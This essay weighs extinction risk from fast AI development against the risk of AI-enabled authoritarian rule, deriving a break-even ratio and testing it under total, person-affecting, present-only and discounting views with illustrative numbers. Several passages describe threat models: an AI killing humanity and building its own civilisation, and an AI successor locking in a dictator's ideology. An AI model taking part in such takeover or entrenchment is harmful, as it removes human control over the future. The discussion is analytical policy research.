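# Extinction, authoritarian rule and free futures: how the ranking changes when only present people count

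## The three futures being ranked and how to compare them

The debate over how fast to develop advanced AI centres on two dangers. One is that companies build systems they cannot control and everyone dies. The other is that an authoritarian state gets the most capable systems first and uses them to dominate everyone else. Steps to reduce the first danger may increase the second, because a country that slows its own AI companies may lose the lead to a rival that keeps going. In the United States, people nearly always take that rival to be China.

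Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making the case for speed in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. That same week Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment science (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz and several lobbyists also using the China argument against ordinary AI regulation,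 which is much milder than a pause.

Some people worry about both. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead. He expects that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

The usual reply to the case for racing is that even a grim authoritarian future has people in it, and that any future with people in charge is far better than extinction. How much better depends on who counts. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people now alive or more like saving 625 quadrillion, one estimate of how many people could ever live. If all those possible lives count, the reply looks overwhelming. But many thoughtful people doubt that the later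 lives should count at all, and without them the reply needs a new argument.

### The three futures

In a *freer future*, written F in formulas, humans stay in charge and most people keep or gain political freedom. A large part of humanity lives under authoritarian government today, so F is an improvement on the present for many people, and they too would lose out if it didn't happen.

In an *authoritarian future*, written A, humans also stay in charge, but an authoritarian state or ruler with advanced AI dominates. Amodei's essay explains why this could be worse than past dictatorships. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how cruel they will be. Autonomous weapons, AI that reads everyone's messages, and AI propaganda tailored to each person would remove that dependence and make the regime very hard to overthrow. At the extreme, Amodei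 fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship", though the essay also allows for several autocratic blocs that repress their own populations and cannot defeat one another. The bad scenario in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, sounds milder: authoritarian regimes shape the world's norms for AI, and the best models automate repression. A covers all these cases. The ruler doesn't have to be foreign, either. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on a list of possible culprits, but democratic governments are second, and AI companies are also on the list.

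*Extinction*, written E, is the death of every human within a short time.

Other outcomes are possible. For example, AI systems might take control but leave people alive, which would not be E, and would not be F or A because humans run both. But three outcomes are enough to state the dispute over racing, and adding more would mostly add guesswork.

Most people would rank F first, A second and E last. That order would settle a choice between A for certain and E for certain, but the actual choice is between two mixtures of chances, so the size of the gaps between the futures also matters. Suppose two people both rank the futures F, A, E. One thinks life under A would be a bit worse than life in F, and the other thinks it would be barely better than death. The second person should accept far more extinction risk to avoid A than the first should. Bessent's "nothing else matters" is a claim about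 these gaps. Taken literally, it implies that the loss from A is at least as large as the loss from extinction, though Bessent presumably didn't intend it as a claim in moral philosophy.

### Whose welfare counts

*Welfare*, or well-being, means how well a life goes for the person living it. A life is *worth living* if the good in it outweighs the bad for that person. A neutral life, which is neither good nor bad for the person living it, scores zero. A life "barely worth living" scores just above zero, and the person living it still has reason to be glad of it.

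On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, defines the value of a population as the number of people times their average quality of life. A world of 100 people at level 10 is therefore as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since both contain 1,000 units. The total view does not distinguish between improving an existing life and adding a new happy one, so the loss from extinction includes the welfare of everyone who would have lived later as well as the welfare of those it kills.

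*Person-affecting views* do draw that distinction. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* defines them as views on which the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists or on whether they will exist whatever we choose. Thornley, who argues against these views, illustrates the disagreement with a choice between two donations of $4,500. The first saves a child from malaria, giving them about 70 more years of good life. The second raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation yields 700 years in expectation, ten times as much as the first. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd might dispute the probabilities, but many people first have the person-affecting thought that the child exists and would be saved from something,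 while most of those future people need never exist.

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and considers it the most common intuition people have on the subject. Narveson's later paper *Population and Having Children Now* says that the existence of people leading good lives is a good thing. But Narveson denies that creating such people benefits them, since before they exist there is nobody to receive the benefit. Person-affecting views differ on whether future people count at all and on what to say about those who would be miserable, and these differences can change the verdict on racing.

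*'Longtermism'* (MacAskill 2019) defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. The total view leads most directly to longtermism, because most of the welfare there could ever be lies in the future, but a longtermist need not hold the total view. A person could care a great deal about whether later generations live in freedom without caring how many of them there are. So a longtermist has grounds to fear A as well as E, if A would last.

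### The break-even ratio

To compare gaps on any of these views, let F, A and E also stand for the value of each outcome on the view in question. Suppose that if a country slows down, the chance of A is *a* and the chance of E is *e*, with F taking the rest. Measuring everything as a loss from the best outcome, the expected value of slowing is

F − *a*(F − A) − *e*(F − E).

Now suppose racing cuts the chance of A by α and raises the chance of E by δ. The expected value of racing is

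F − (*a* − α)(F − A) − (*e* + δ)(F − E).

Subtract the first from the second and most of it cancels, which leaves

α(F − A) − δ(F − E).

The first term is what racing gains by making authoritarian rule less likely. The second is what it costs by making extinction more likely. Racing is worth it only if the gain is larger, and rearranging gives the condition

δ/α < R, where R = (F − A)/(F − E).

R is the *break-even ratio*: the loss from getting A instead of F, divided by the loss from getting E instead of F. It is the largest increase in extinction risk, in percentage points, worth accepting to make A one percentage point less likely. If R is 0.1, a policy that makes authoritarian rule ten percentage points less likely is worth adopting only if it raises extinction risk by at most one point.

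An R of 0 means that A is as good as F, so there is nothing to gain by racing. An R of 1 means that A is as bad as extinction, and above 1 it is worse. Between 0 and 1, the order is the familiar F, then A, then E, and a higher R puts A closer to E. The starting chances *a* and *e* have dropped out, so people who disagree about how much danger the world is already in can still agree on whether a given trade is good.

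The rule assumes that each outcome should be weighted by its probability, which excludes giving extra weight to a small chance of the very worst outcome. It also assumes that F is better than E. Most people will readily accept this, but some views that count future misery and ignore future happiness put it in doubt, and if F were worse than E, the inequality would flip.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) computes a similar threshold, the highest risk of universal death at which launching superintelligence would still lengthen the expected lives of people now alive. The alternative in that paper is never launching it, so the benefit weighed against the risk is longer life, whereas here it is a lower chance of dictatorship.

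### The baseline numbers and the standard gamble

The simplest way to put numbers into R is to count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Bostrom estimates that they have 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounding. This is crude, since people who have already reached thirty will on average live past 73, but it is accurate enough here. Let a year of life in F have quality 1, a year no better than being dead have quality 0, and a year under A have quality 0.8.

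Extinction then removes 8 billion × 40 × 1 = 320 billion life-years. Authoritarian rule lowers the quality of those same years by a fifth, which is equivalent to losing 64 billion life-years. For one person, 40 years under authoritarian rule would be worth the same as 32 years in freedom. Dividing 64 by 320 gives R = 0.2.

As long as the same people live equally long in F and in A, the 8 billion and the 40 years cancel, and R is just 1 minus the quality of life under A. R therefore depends entirely on the assumed value of 0.8. Evidence on how people weigh oppression against death could raise or lower that value substantially.

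The *standard gamble* supplies the other half of the comparison:

| | Freer future (F) | Authoritarian future (A) | Extinction (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Racing | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Racing cuts the risk of A by 20 percentage points and adds 10 points of risk of E, so δ/α is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Racing is attractive because it raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%, but on the baseline numbers that isn't enough to justify it. With R at 0.2, a 20-point cut in the risk of A justifies at most 4 extra points of extinction risk, and racing adds 10. Other moral views change R, some of them by a lot. Using the same gamble for each view makes their verdicts comparable. A view favours racing if its R is above 0.5.

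The percentages are illustrative, and some are surely wrong. For example, slowing would not bring the risk of extinction to zero. The 10% under racing (δ) is only the risk that racing adds, whereas Hubinger's figure is a guess at the total risk over the next decade.

The most contestable number is α, because the gamble assumes that racing makes an authoritarian future less likely. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing commonly assert that China would race whatever America did, and that an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms. If American speed makes China go faster, α shrinks. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that Beijing may even be more willing than Washington to slow down. It cites China's refusal of advanced Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, and Chinese court rulings that protect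 workers from replacement by AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a government planning for a long race might also refuse foreign chips to build up its own industry, as the essay acknowledges.

Countries could also slow down together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would give neither country the lead if it worked. Amodei doubts that it would, because he sees no way to enforce it. He prefers to deny China chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. Anthropic's policy paper takes a similar position and warns that a close race would put pressure on companies to skip safety measures. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in the conclusion that democracies should keep building. Still, if a lead gained through chip controls did give developers time to be careful, it would lower the chance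 of A while adding less extinction risk than the gamble's second row.

People also disagree about what would follow from a Chinese lead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that what matters about a foreign power is whether it is aggressive. That is a fair point about conquest, but it is less relevant to the people who already live under the regime, whom Amodei names as the most likely victims. An American win might also fail to produce F. One reader, commenting under the essay on China, calls it naive to expect an elected leader with such a tool not to use it to stay in power.

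The verdicts are sensitive to these assumptions. If racing cut the chance of A by only 10 points instead of 20, for the same 10 points of added extinction risk, δ/α would be 1, and racing would make sense only on a view that ranks authoritarian rule below extinction. If racing didn't cut the chance of A at all, it wouldn't make sense on any view that counts extinction as a loss.

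## The ranking when all future people count

Longtermists often explain why extinction would be so bad with a comparison from *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Parfit (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger gap between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

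Parfit considers the second gap larger because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If anyone survives to rebuild, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. If only the deaths mattered, the first gap would be 99 times the second, since with today's population the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and total war would kill another 80 million.

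Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, who wanted to prevent extinction but didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, most people in the US and China saw preventing extinction as an important priority alongside others like healthcare and education.

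Parfit thought that people with quite different values should agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others care more about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would mourn the lost achievements. But the two groups might disagree about an authoritarian future. A rich and populous dictatorship could contain an enormous amount of happiness, but if it never ended, it could permanently prevent a just world.

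### How many people there could be

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for each second of delay. If future people could be simulated minds running on computers powered by whole stars, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

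Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor building advanced technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1% of a billion-year future. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On the total view, then, getting to the future sooner is a very weak reason to race. The extra risk can be justified only if racing improves what that future is like, for example by making dictatorship less likely.

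In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give more cautious numbers. Their "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ future people assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸ and their main one is 10²⁴, which they think is the least any reasonable person should expect. The main estimate is so high because a small chance of a huge population dominates the average. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

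Even on their restricted estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives, so their case that extinction would be terrible doesn't depend on the high estimates. They also argue that the case holds under several changes to the theory of population ethics.

In the standard gamble, racing's 10 extra points of extinction risk mean an expected loss of 10 trillion lives on the restricted estimate. Racing also makes A 20 points less likely. If life under A has quality 0.8 for everyone who ever lives, A would destroy a fifth of the value of 10¹⁴ lives, so the gain is worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 10¹⁴, or 4 trillion lives. On the main estimate, the loss is 10²³ lives and the gain is 4 × 10²². Both are ten billion times larger than on the restricted estimate, so the gain is still 40% of the loss.

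If we set the value of F to 1 and the value of extinction to 0 for simplicity, slowing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 and racing is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84. Slowing is therefore better on the total view when R is 0.2, the same as for the 8 billion people alive today.

The vast number of future people makes both extinction and a lasting dictatorship vast losses, which undercuts the usual reply to the case for racing. Population estimates matter a great deal when deciding whether to spend money on preventing extinction or on malaria nets, but they don't help in weighing extinction against dictatorship.

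### How much of the future a dictatorship would cost

What does help is knowing how much of F's long-run value A would keep. With extinction at zero, R is 1 minus that share.

| Value of A as a share of F | R | Slowing | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| −50% (the average life is bad) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

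So a longtermist could coherently support either policy. Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk could favour either one, depending on whether A would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential, which he counts as an existential outcome. If it would, the existential risk in the standard gamble is 50% with slowing and 40% with racing. If it wouldn't, the figures are 0% and 10%.

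Greaves and MacAskill describe how A might do it, in what they call an entrenchment scenario. An authoritarian country develops superintelligence first, with a big enough lead to dominate the world, and AI police and soldiers keep its leader in power, much as Amodei fears. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor, perhaps one that has learned the leader's goals or a digital copy of the leader's brain. The successor doesn't age and can copy itself, so the ideology could last as long as civilisation does.

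The population in this scenario could still be very large. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a ruler with almost any ambition, such as building the grandest possible temples, would want more resources and more workers. The workers might be mostly AIs, which could have moral status, and the ruler might also want many human followers. If nobody in power cared how the workers' lives went, the average life could be bad, in which case R would exceed 1.

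A larger population can also make the total view rank A above F. If A contained 30% more people than F, at quality 0.8, it would be worth 1.04, more than F. This follows directly from adding up welfare, though most people will find it hard to believe that a dictatorship could make up for lost freedom by having more subjects.

MacAskill (2025) has since argued in *Better Futures* that longtermists pay too little attention to how good the future would be if humanity survives. He approximates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of surviving this century by how good the future would be in that case. Extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach scores 1. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would score 0.1 on average, which is close to what MacAskill believes. Removing all the extinction risk would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making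 every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

MacAskill puts the two goals only "in the same ballpark of priority", because it's unclear how much anyone can do now to improve the far future. The argument also fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely, as Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* acknowledges. (Forethought is the research organisation that published the series.)

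MacAskill's series does not by itself support racing, although it lists reducing the concentration of power as a promising way to improve surviving futures. The factor of 36 compares an average future with the best feasible one, whereas R compares A with F. A future in which most people are politically free could still fall far short of the best. If F scores 0.1 and A scores 0.08, A misses 92% of what is possible, but R is only 0.2. For R to reach 0.9 with the same F, A would have to score 0.01.

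OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, applies this reasoning to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). OscarD, who works in international AI governance, takes a fairly utilitarian view and expects average welfare in a CCP-dominated future to be fairly high. Today's persecution of minorities would be a small part of a future with trillions of people. A regime that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, although OscarD admits that entrenched dictatorships have rarely loosened their control. Superintelligent planners would probably also avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward.

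Even so, OscarD thinks such a future would miss most of the possible value. The best futures probably depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and a pluralistic society is more likely to find them and take them seriously. For example, a society that never extended its concern to animals or digital minds could go badly wrong if the future contained huge numbers of them. OscarD blames China's system of government more than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is much more pluralistic.

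The R this argument supports depends on how likely a free world is to reach the best feasible future. Suppose a free world has a 10% chance of reaching it and otherwise scores 0.02, while an authoritarian world always scores 0.02. F is then worth 0.118 on average, and R is about 0.83, which is high enough to justify racing in the standard gamble. If the chance were only 1%, F would be worth about 0.03 and R would be about 0.33, which is too low. Replying to a reader, OscarD was fairly confident that a US-led future would be better but "quite uncertain" how much better, and R depends on the size of that difference.

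### Whether either outcome would be permanent

A high R also requires A to last. The philosopher McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, discussed a very similar choice during the Cold War. If America gave up its nuclear weapons, nuclear war would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely. He saw that the worse nuclear war is relative to domination, the more extra risk of domination one should accept to avoid war. This is the idea behind the break-even ratio. He argued that it matters more that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever", and the Soviet Union collapsed five years later.

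On the total view, how long a dictatorship lasts matters a great deal. Suppose life under a regime is worth nothing, and the regime lasts 500 years. Humanity then recovers fully and lives out the rest of a million-year future with a steady population. The regime has destroyed 0.05% of the value of F, so R is 0.0005. Cutting the risk of such a regime by 20 percentage points would justify at most 0.01 percentage points of extra extinction risk. Only a dictatorship that lasts for a large share of the future, or that does permanent damage, can be nearly as bad as extinction.

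Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that AI could make a regime last that long. MacAskill accepts that history so far has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks that causes of change such as the deaths of dictators, successors with different values, and interference by foreign rivals may disappear. A state that dominated the world could train an AI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and army. The state could store copies of the AI in many places and reload the original now and then to check that its successors still had the same goals. It might also design new people, or digital minds, who sincerely supported the regime.

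One reader objected to OscarD's view, saying that the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could be used to lock values in. It probably could, but a regime would first need an overwhelming lead. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* calls the common assumption that AI would provide such a lead "tremendously underexamined". The regime would also have to want to freeze its values, and succeed in doing so.

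If a permanent dictatorship would lose 90% of the value of F and a temporary one would lose almost nothing, R is 0.9 times the chance that the dictatorship is permanent. Racing would then be worth it in the standard gamble only if that chance were above 56%. This is a demanding condition because A also covers milder cases, such as a world of several rival autocracies.

Extinction might not be final either. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If that didn't happen, there might be an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Together, these put the chance of a replacement at about 75%. If the replacements were as good as F on average, extinction would be worth 0.75 instead of 0. With A at 0.8, R would rise to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and racing would narrowly win,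 0.915 to 0.90.

However, the extinction risk from racing comes from AI. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, which would then be in the way of any other species or aliens. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) notes that if the AI filled space with worthless things, displacing aliens who would have used it well, this could be worse than nothing. Replacement therefore strengthens the case for racing only if the AI's civilisation would be worth having.

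### What changes when fewer people count

Someone who stops counting future people hasn't thereby found a reason to race. If A has quality 0.8 for every generation, both losses shrink by the same proportion and R stays at 0.2. R changes if present and later people would fare differently under A:

| Life under A | R if everyone counts | R if only present people count |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.8 for every generation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
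| Quality 0.4 for people alive now, then full recovery | about 0 | 0.6 |
| Quality 0.8 for people alive now, then 10% of F's value forever | about 0.9 | 0.2 |

In the standard gamble, avoiding a harsh but temporary dictatorship justifies racing only if later people don't count, while avoiding a mild one that permanently closes off the best futures justifies racing only if they do.

R also changes on views that treat a missing life differently from a worse life. Suppose it's bad if later people live worse lives, but not if they never exist. The loss from extinction would then be only the 320 billion life-years that people alive today have left. Under a lasting dictatorship at quality 0.8, 10¹⁴ later people living 70 years each would lose the equivalent of 1.4 quadrillion life-years. R would be above 4,000, and almost any risk of extinction would be worth taking to avoid A.

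## The ranking when only people alive now, or soon, count

Effective altruists who tell strangers about extinction risk often hear that they should help people who already exist. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* (tlevin, 2022) describes a student who cared about children going hungry today and not about people who might live one day. Taken strictly, this is the *present-only view*, which philosophers call presentism. It holds that an act is good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody alive when it is done.

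The case for counting only these people is that only they can have a claim on whoever makes the decision. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses decades of life, and someone jailed by a dictator loses their freedom, so both have a claim. A person whose parents never met has none, because there is no such person. One commenter on the essay asks whether people should feel guilty about all the children they could have conceived and didn't. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives an early estimate that counting future lives makes the destruction of the Earth ten million times as costly, but notes that this raises the question "a cost to whom?"

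In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer objects that the total view would also require everyone alive to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future contains 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰.

These are good reasons to deny that people who never exist lose anything. The present-only view also gives no weight to people who will certainly exist, such as the children who will start school ten years from now. That is much harder to defend, but it makes the three futures very simple to compare.

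### The standard gamble for 8 billion people

The baseline numbers already count only people alive today, so R is 0.2. In the standard gamble, slowing gives the average person the equivalent of 36 more years of free life, and racing gives them 33.6. Racing becomes the better choice only if the quality of life under A is below 0.5, meaning that 40 more years under the regime would be worse for people than 20 in freedom.

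The 0.5 is an average over everyone alive, and cruelty to a minority might not bring the average that low. Suppose the regime makes life worse than death for one person in ten, at a quality of −0.5, and everyone else's life has a quality of 0.8. The average is then 0.67, and R is 0.33. A would rank below extinction on this view only if the average were below zero. If everyone else stayed at 0.8, more than 60% of the world's population would have to be living at −0.5.

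Some people who like the argument about complaints won't want to average them. The people at −0.5 lose more under A than anyone loses by dying, so if the strongest individual complaint decides the ranking, A is worse than extinction even though most people under it live fairly well. The usual present-only calculation makes the further assumption that gains and losses should be added up across people.

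### What extinction costs people alive today

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis tested the common belief that extinction risk matters only on the total view. He started with a population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total.

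Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would lower the century's risk from 1% to 0.99%. One year of the project would save about 330,000 life-years in expectation. The estimated cost per life-year ran from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of about $9,200. (Simple division gives about $3,000. The mean is higher presumably because the model uses ranges for its inputs, and the cases where the money achieves little are very expensive.)

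At that price, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than the best global health charities, but it compares well with marginal healthcare spending in rich countries. Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction was a good use of money but probably not the best one. He warned that the choice of probability distributions alone could change the result by a factor of two.

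Several readers thought the inputs were too pessimistic. One proposed a 10% risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and supposed that $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%. This would save 8 million lives in expectation at $125 each, compared with $3,000 or more per life saved with malaria nets. Lewis had expected such disagreement and pointed out that it is about facts, not population ethics. Another reader noted that most work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which are much more likely.

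A more basic objection was that the average year of human life may not be very good. Lewis replied that in a recent round of the World Values Survey, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of people said they were happy. The critic answered that evolution may have made people overrate their own lives. This dispute also matters for racing, because if life in F were only slightly better than death, people would lose little from extinction, and a given amount of oppression would produce a higher R.

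Newer estimates make prevention look much better. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

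- With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs, and think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

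They also think longtermists should prefer this argument in politics. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to tax living people heavily for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

Jones (2025) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With no weight on future generations, the best policy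 in this version is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger has passed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raised the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

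Lewis, Shulman and Thornley, and Jones all weigh extinction against money. Their estimates are good evidence that someone who cares only about living people should pay a lot to avoid extinction, but none of them estimates how much avoiding dictatorship is worth. Such a person could accept every figure and still favour racing if they thought life under A would be bad enough.

### Counting people who will live soon

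Most people would say that a child born next year matters. One way to include such children is to pick a horizon, such as 100 years, and count everyone's welfare up to then. With a steady population of 8 billion, extinction now would eliminate 800 billion life-years within the horizon. The drawback is the sharp cutoff, which gives a year of life in 2127 no weight even though a year in 2125 counts fully.

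Discounting replaces the cutoff with a gradual decline. At a rate *r*, a life-year *t* years from now has weight e^(−*rt*), and the weights over all future time add up to 1/*r*. A rate of 3% makes the whole future worth about 33 years at full weight. For 8 billion people, that is about 267 billion life-years, a little less than the 320 billion on the present-only view. At 1.5%, it is about 533 billion.

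The totals for 3% discounting and the present-only view are close, but they cover different people. At 3%, about 30% of the weight falls more than 40 years from now, when many of the people alive will have been born after today. As before, this difference changes R only if life under the regime gets better or worse over time. In the table, everyone alive today lives exactly 40 more years.

| Method | Loss from extinction (billion life-years) | R if A has quality 0.3 for 40 years, then full recovery | R if A has quality 0.8 for 40 years, then 0.2 forever |
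|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 320 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Discounting at 3% | 267 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Discounting at 1.5% | 533 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100-year horizon | 800 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Racing ranks above slowing only if R is above 0.5. For a harsh regime that collapses after 40 years, only the present-only view favours racing, although 3% discounting comes very close. For a regime that starts mild and then hardens, the present-only view and 3% discounting favour slowing. The 100-year horizon favours racing, as does halving the discount rate to 1.5%.

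It is hard to say which discount rate is right. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies use rates between 2% and 7%, partly because money can earn a return elsewhere. That is a reason to discount dollars, but it doesn't make a death in 2060 less bad than a death today. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. If that were the right rate for moral decisions, human extinction would be about as bad as everyone losing three years of life. But Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, give moral arguments for some discounting. They defend caring less about wellbeing the further in the future it is, on grounds that include equality and special duties.

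Growiec and Prettner trace impatience to the risk of death. A selfish person discounts next year by the chance of not living to see it, and doesn't care whether they would die alone or with everyone else. A person who cares about their descendants can be more patient, since children replace the dead, but extinction would kill the children too. So when people believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing it. This impatience may explain some of the world's neglect of the problem, but it isn't a reason to discount the losses in the standard gamble. The gamble already gives extinction its own probability, so a discount rate for the same risk would count it twice.

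Without discounting, extinction stands out from other disasters only if humanity would recover from them, as Parfit assumed. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the total view for the sake of argument but question whether humanity would recover. They assume that governments, which care about people alive now, already divide their safety budgets so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good for present people. A longtermist with extra money should then look at the percentage of all lives lost in the long run divided by the percentage lost immediately. For extinction, this ratio is 1.

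For smaller disasters it depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models:

- If natural resources limit the population, as Malthus thought, survivors have more to go around, raise larger families and make up the loss. The ratio is below 1, and extinction does stand out.
- If social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would have been for as long as the norms last. The ratio is 1.
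- In the Barro–Becker model, a standard economic model of fertility, survivors are richer but their time is also worth more, which makes children costlier. In the authors' calibration, a disaster that kills more than 13% of people reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage.

A war that destroyed half the people and half the capital would leave each survivor about as rich as before. In standard economic models, survivors would then have no reason to have larger families, so the ratio is again 1. Alexandrie and Eden also estimate that malaria nets combined with large transfers of wealth could add about 1,000 times as many lives per dollar as biosecurity work. They don't mean that number literally, since it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold for as long as humanity lasts, and cloning or mind-uploading could make the model obsolete.

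If the ratio is close to 1, it matters less whether future people count. If an authoritarian regime's wars killed a tenth of humanity and destroyed a tenth of its capital, those deaths alone would make R about 0.1, whether we count only present people or everyone who will ever live.

### When the disaster arrives

On the present-only view, a disaster matters less the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose everyone dies at 80 and today's 8 billion people are spread evenly across ages 0 to 80. They then have 40 years left on average, as in the baseline.

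| Extinction happens | People alive today who die in it | Life-years they lose |
|---|---|---|
| now | 8 billion | 320 billion |
| in 10 years | 7 billion | 245 billion |
| in 30 years | 5 billion | 125 billion |
| in 50 years | 3 billion | 45 billion |
| in 80 years | none | none |

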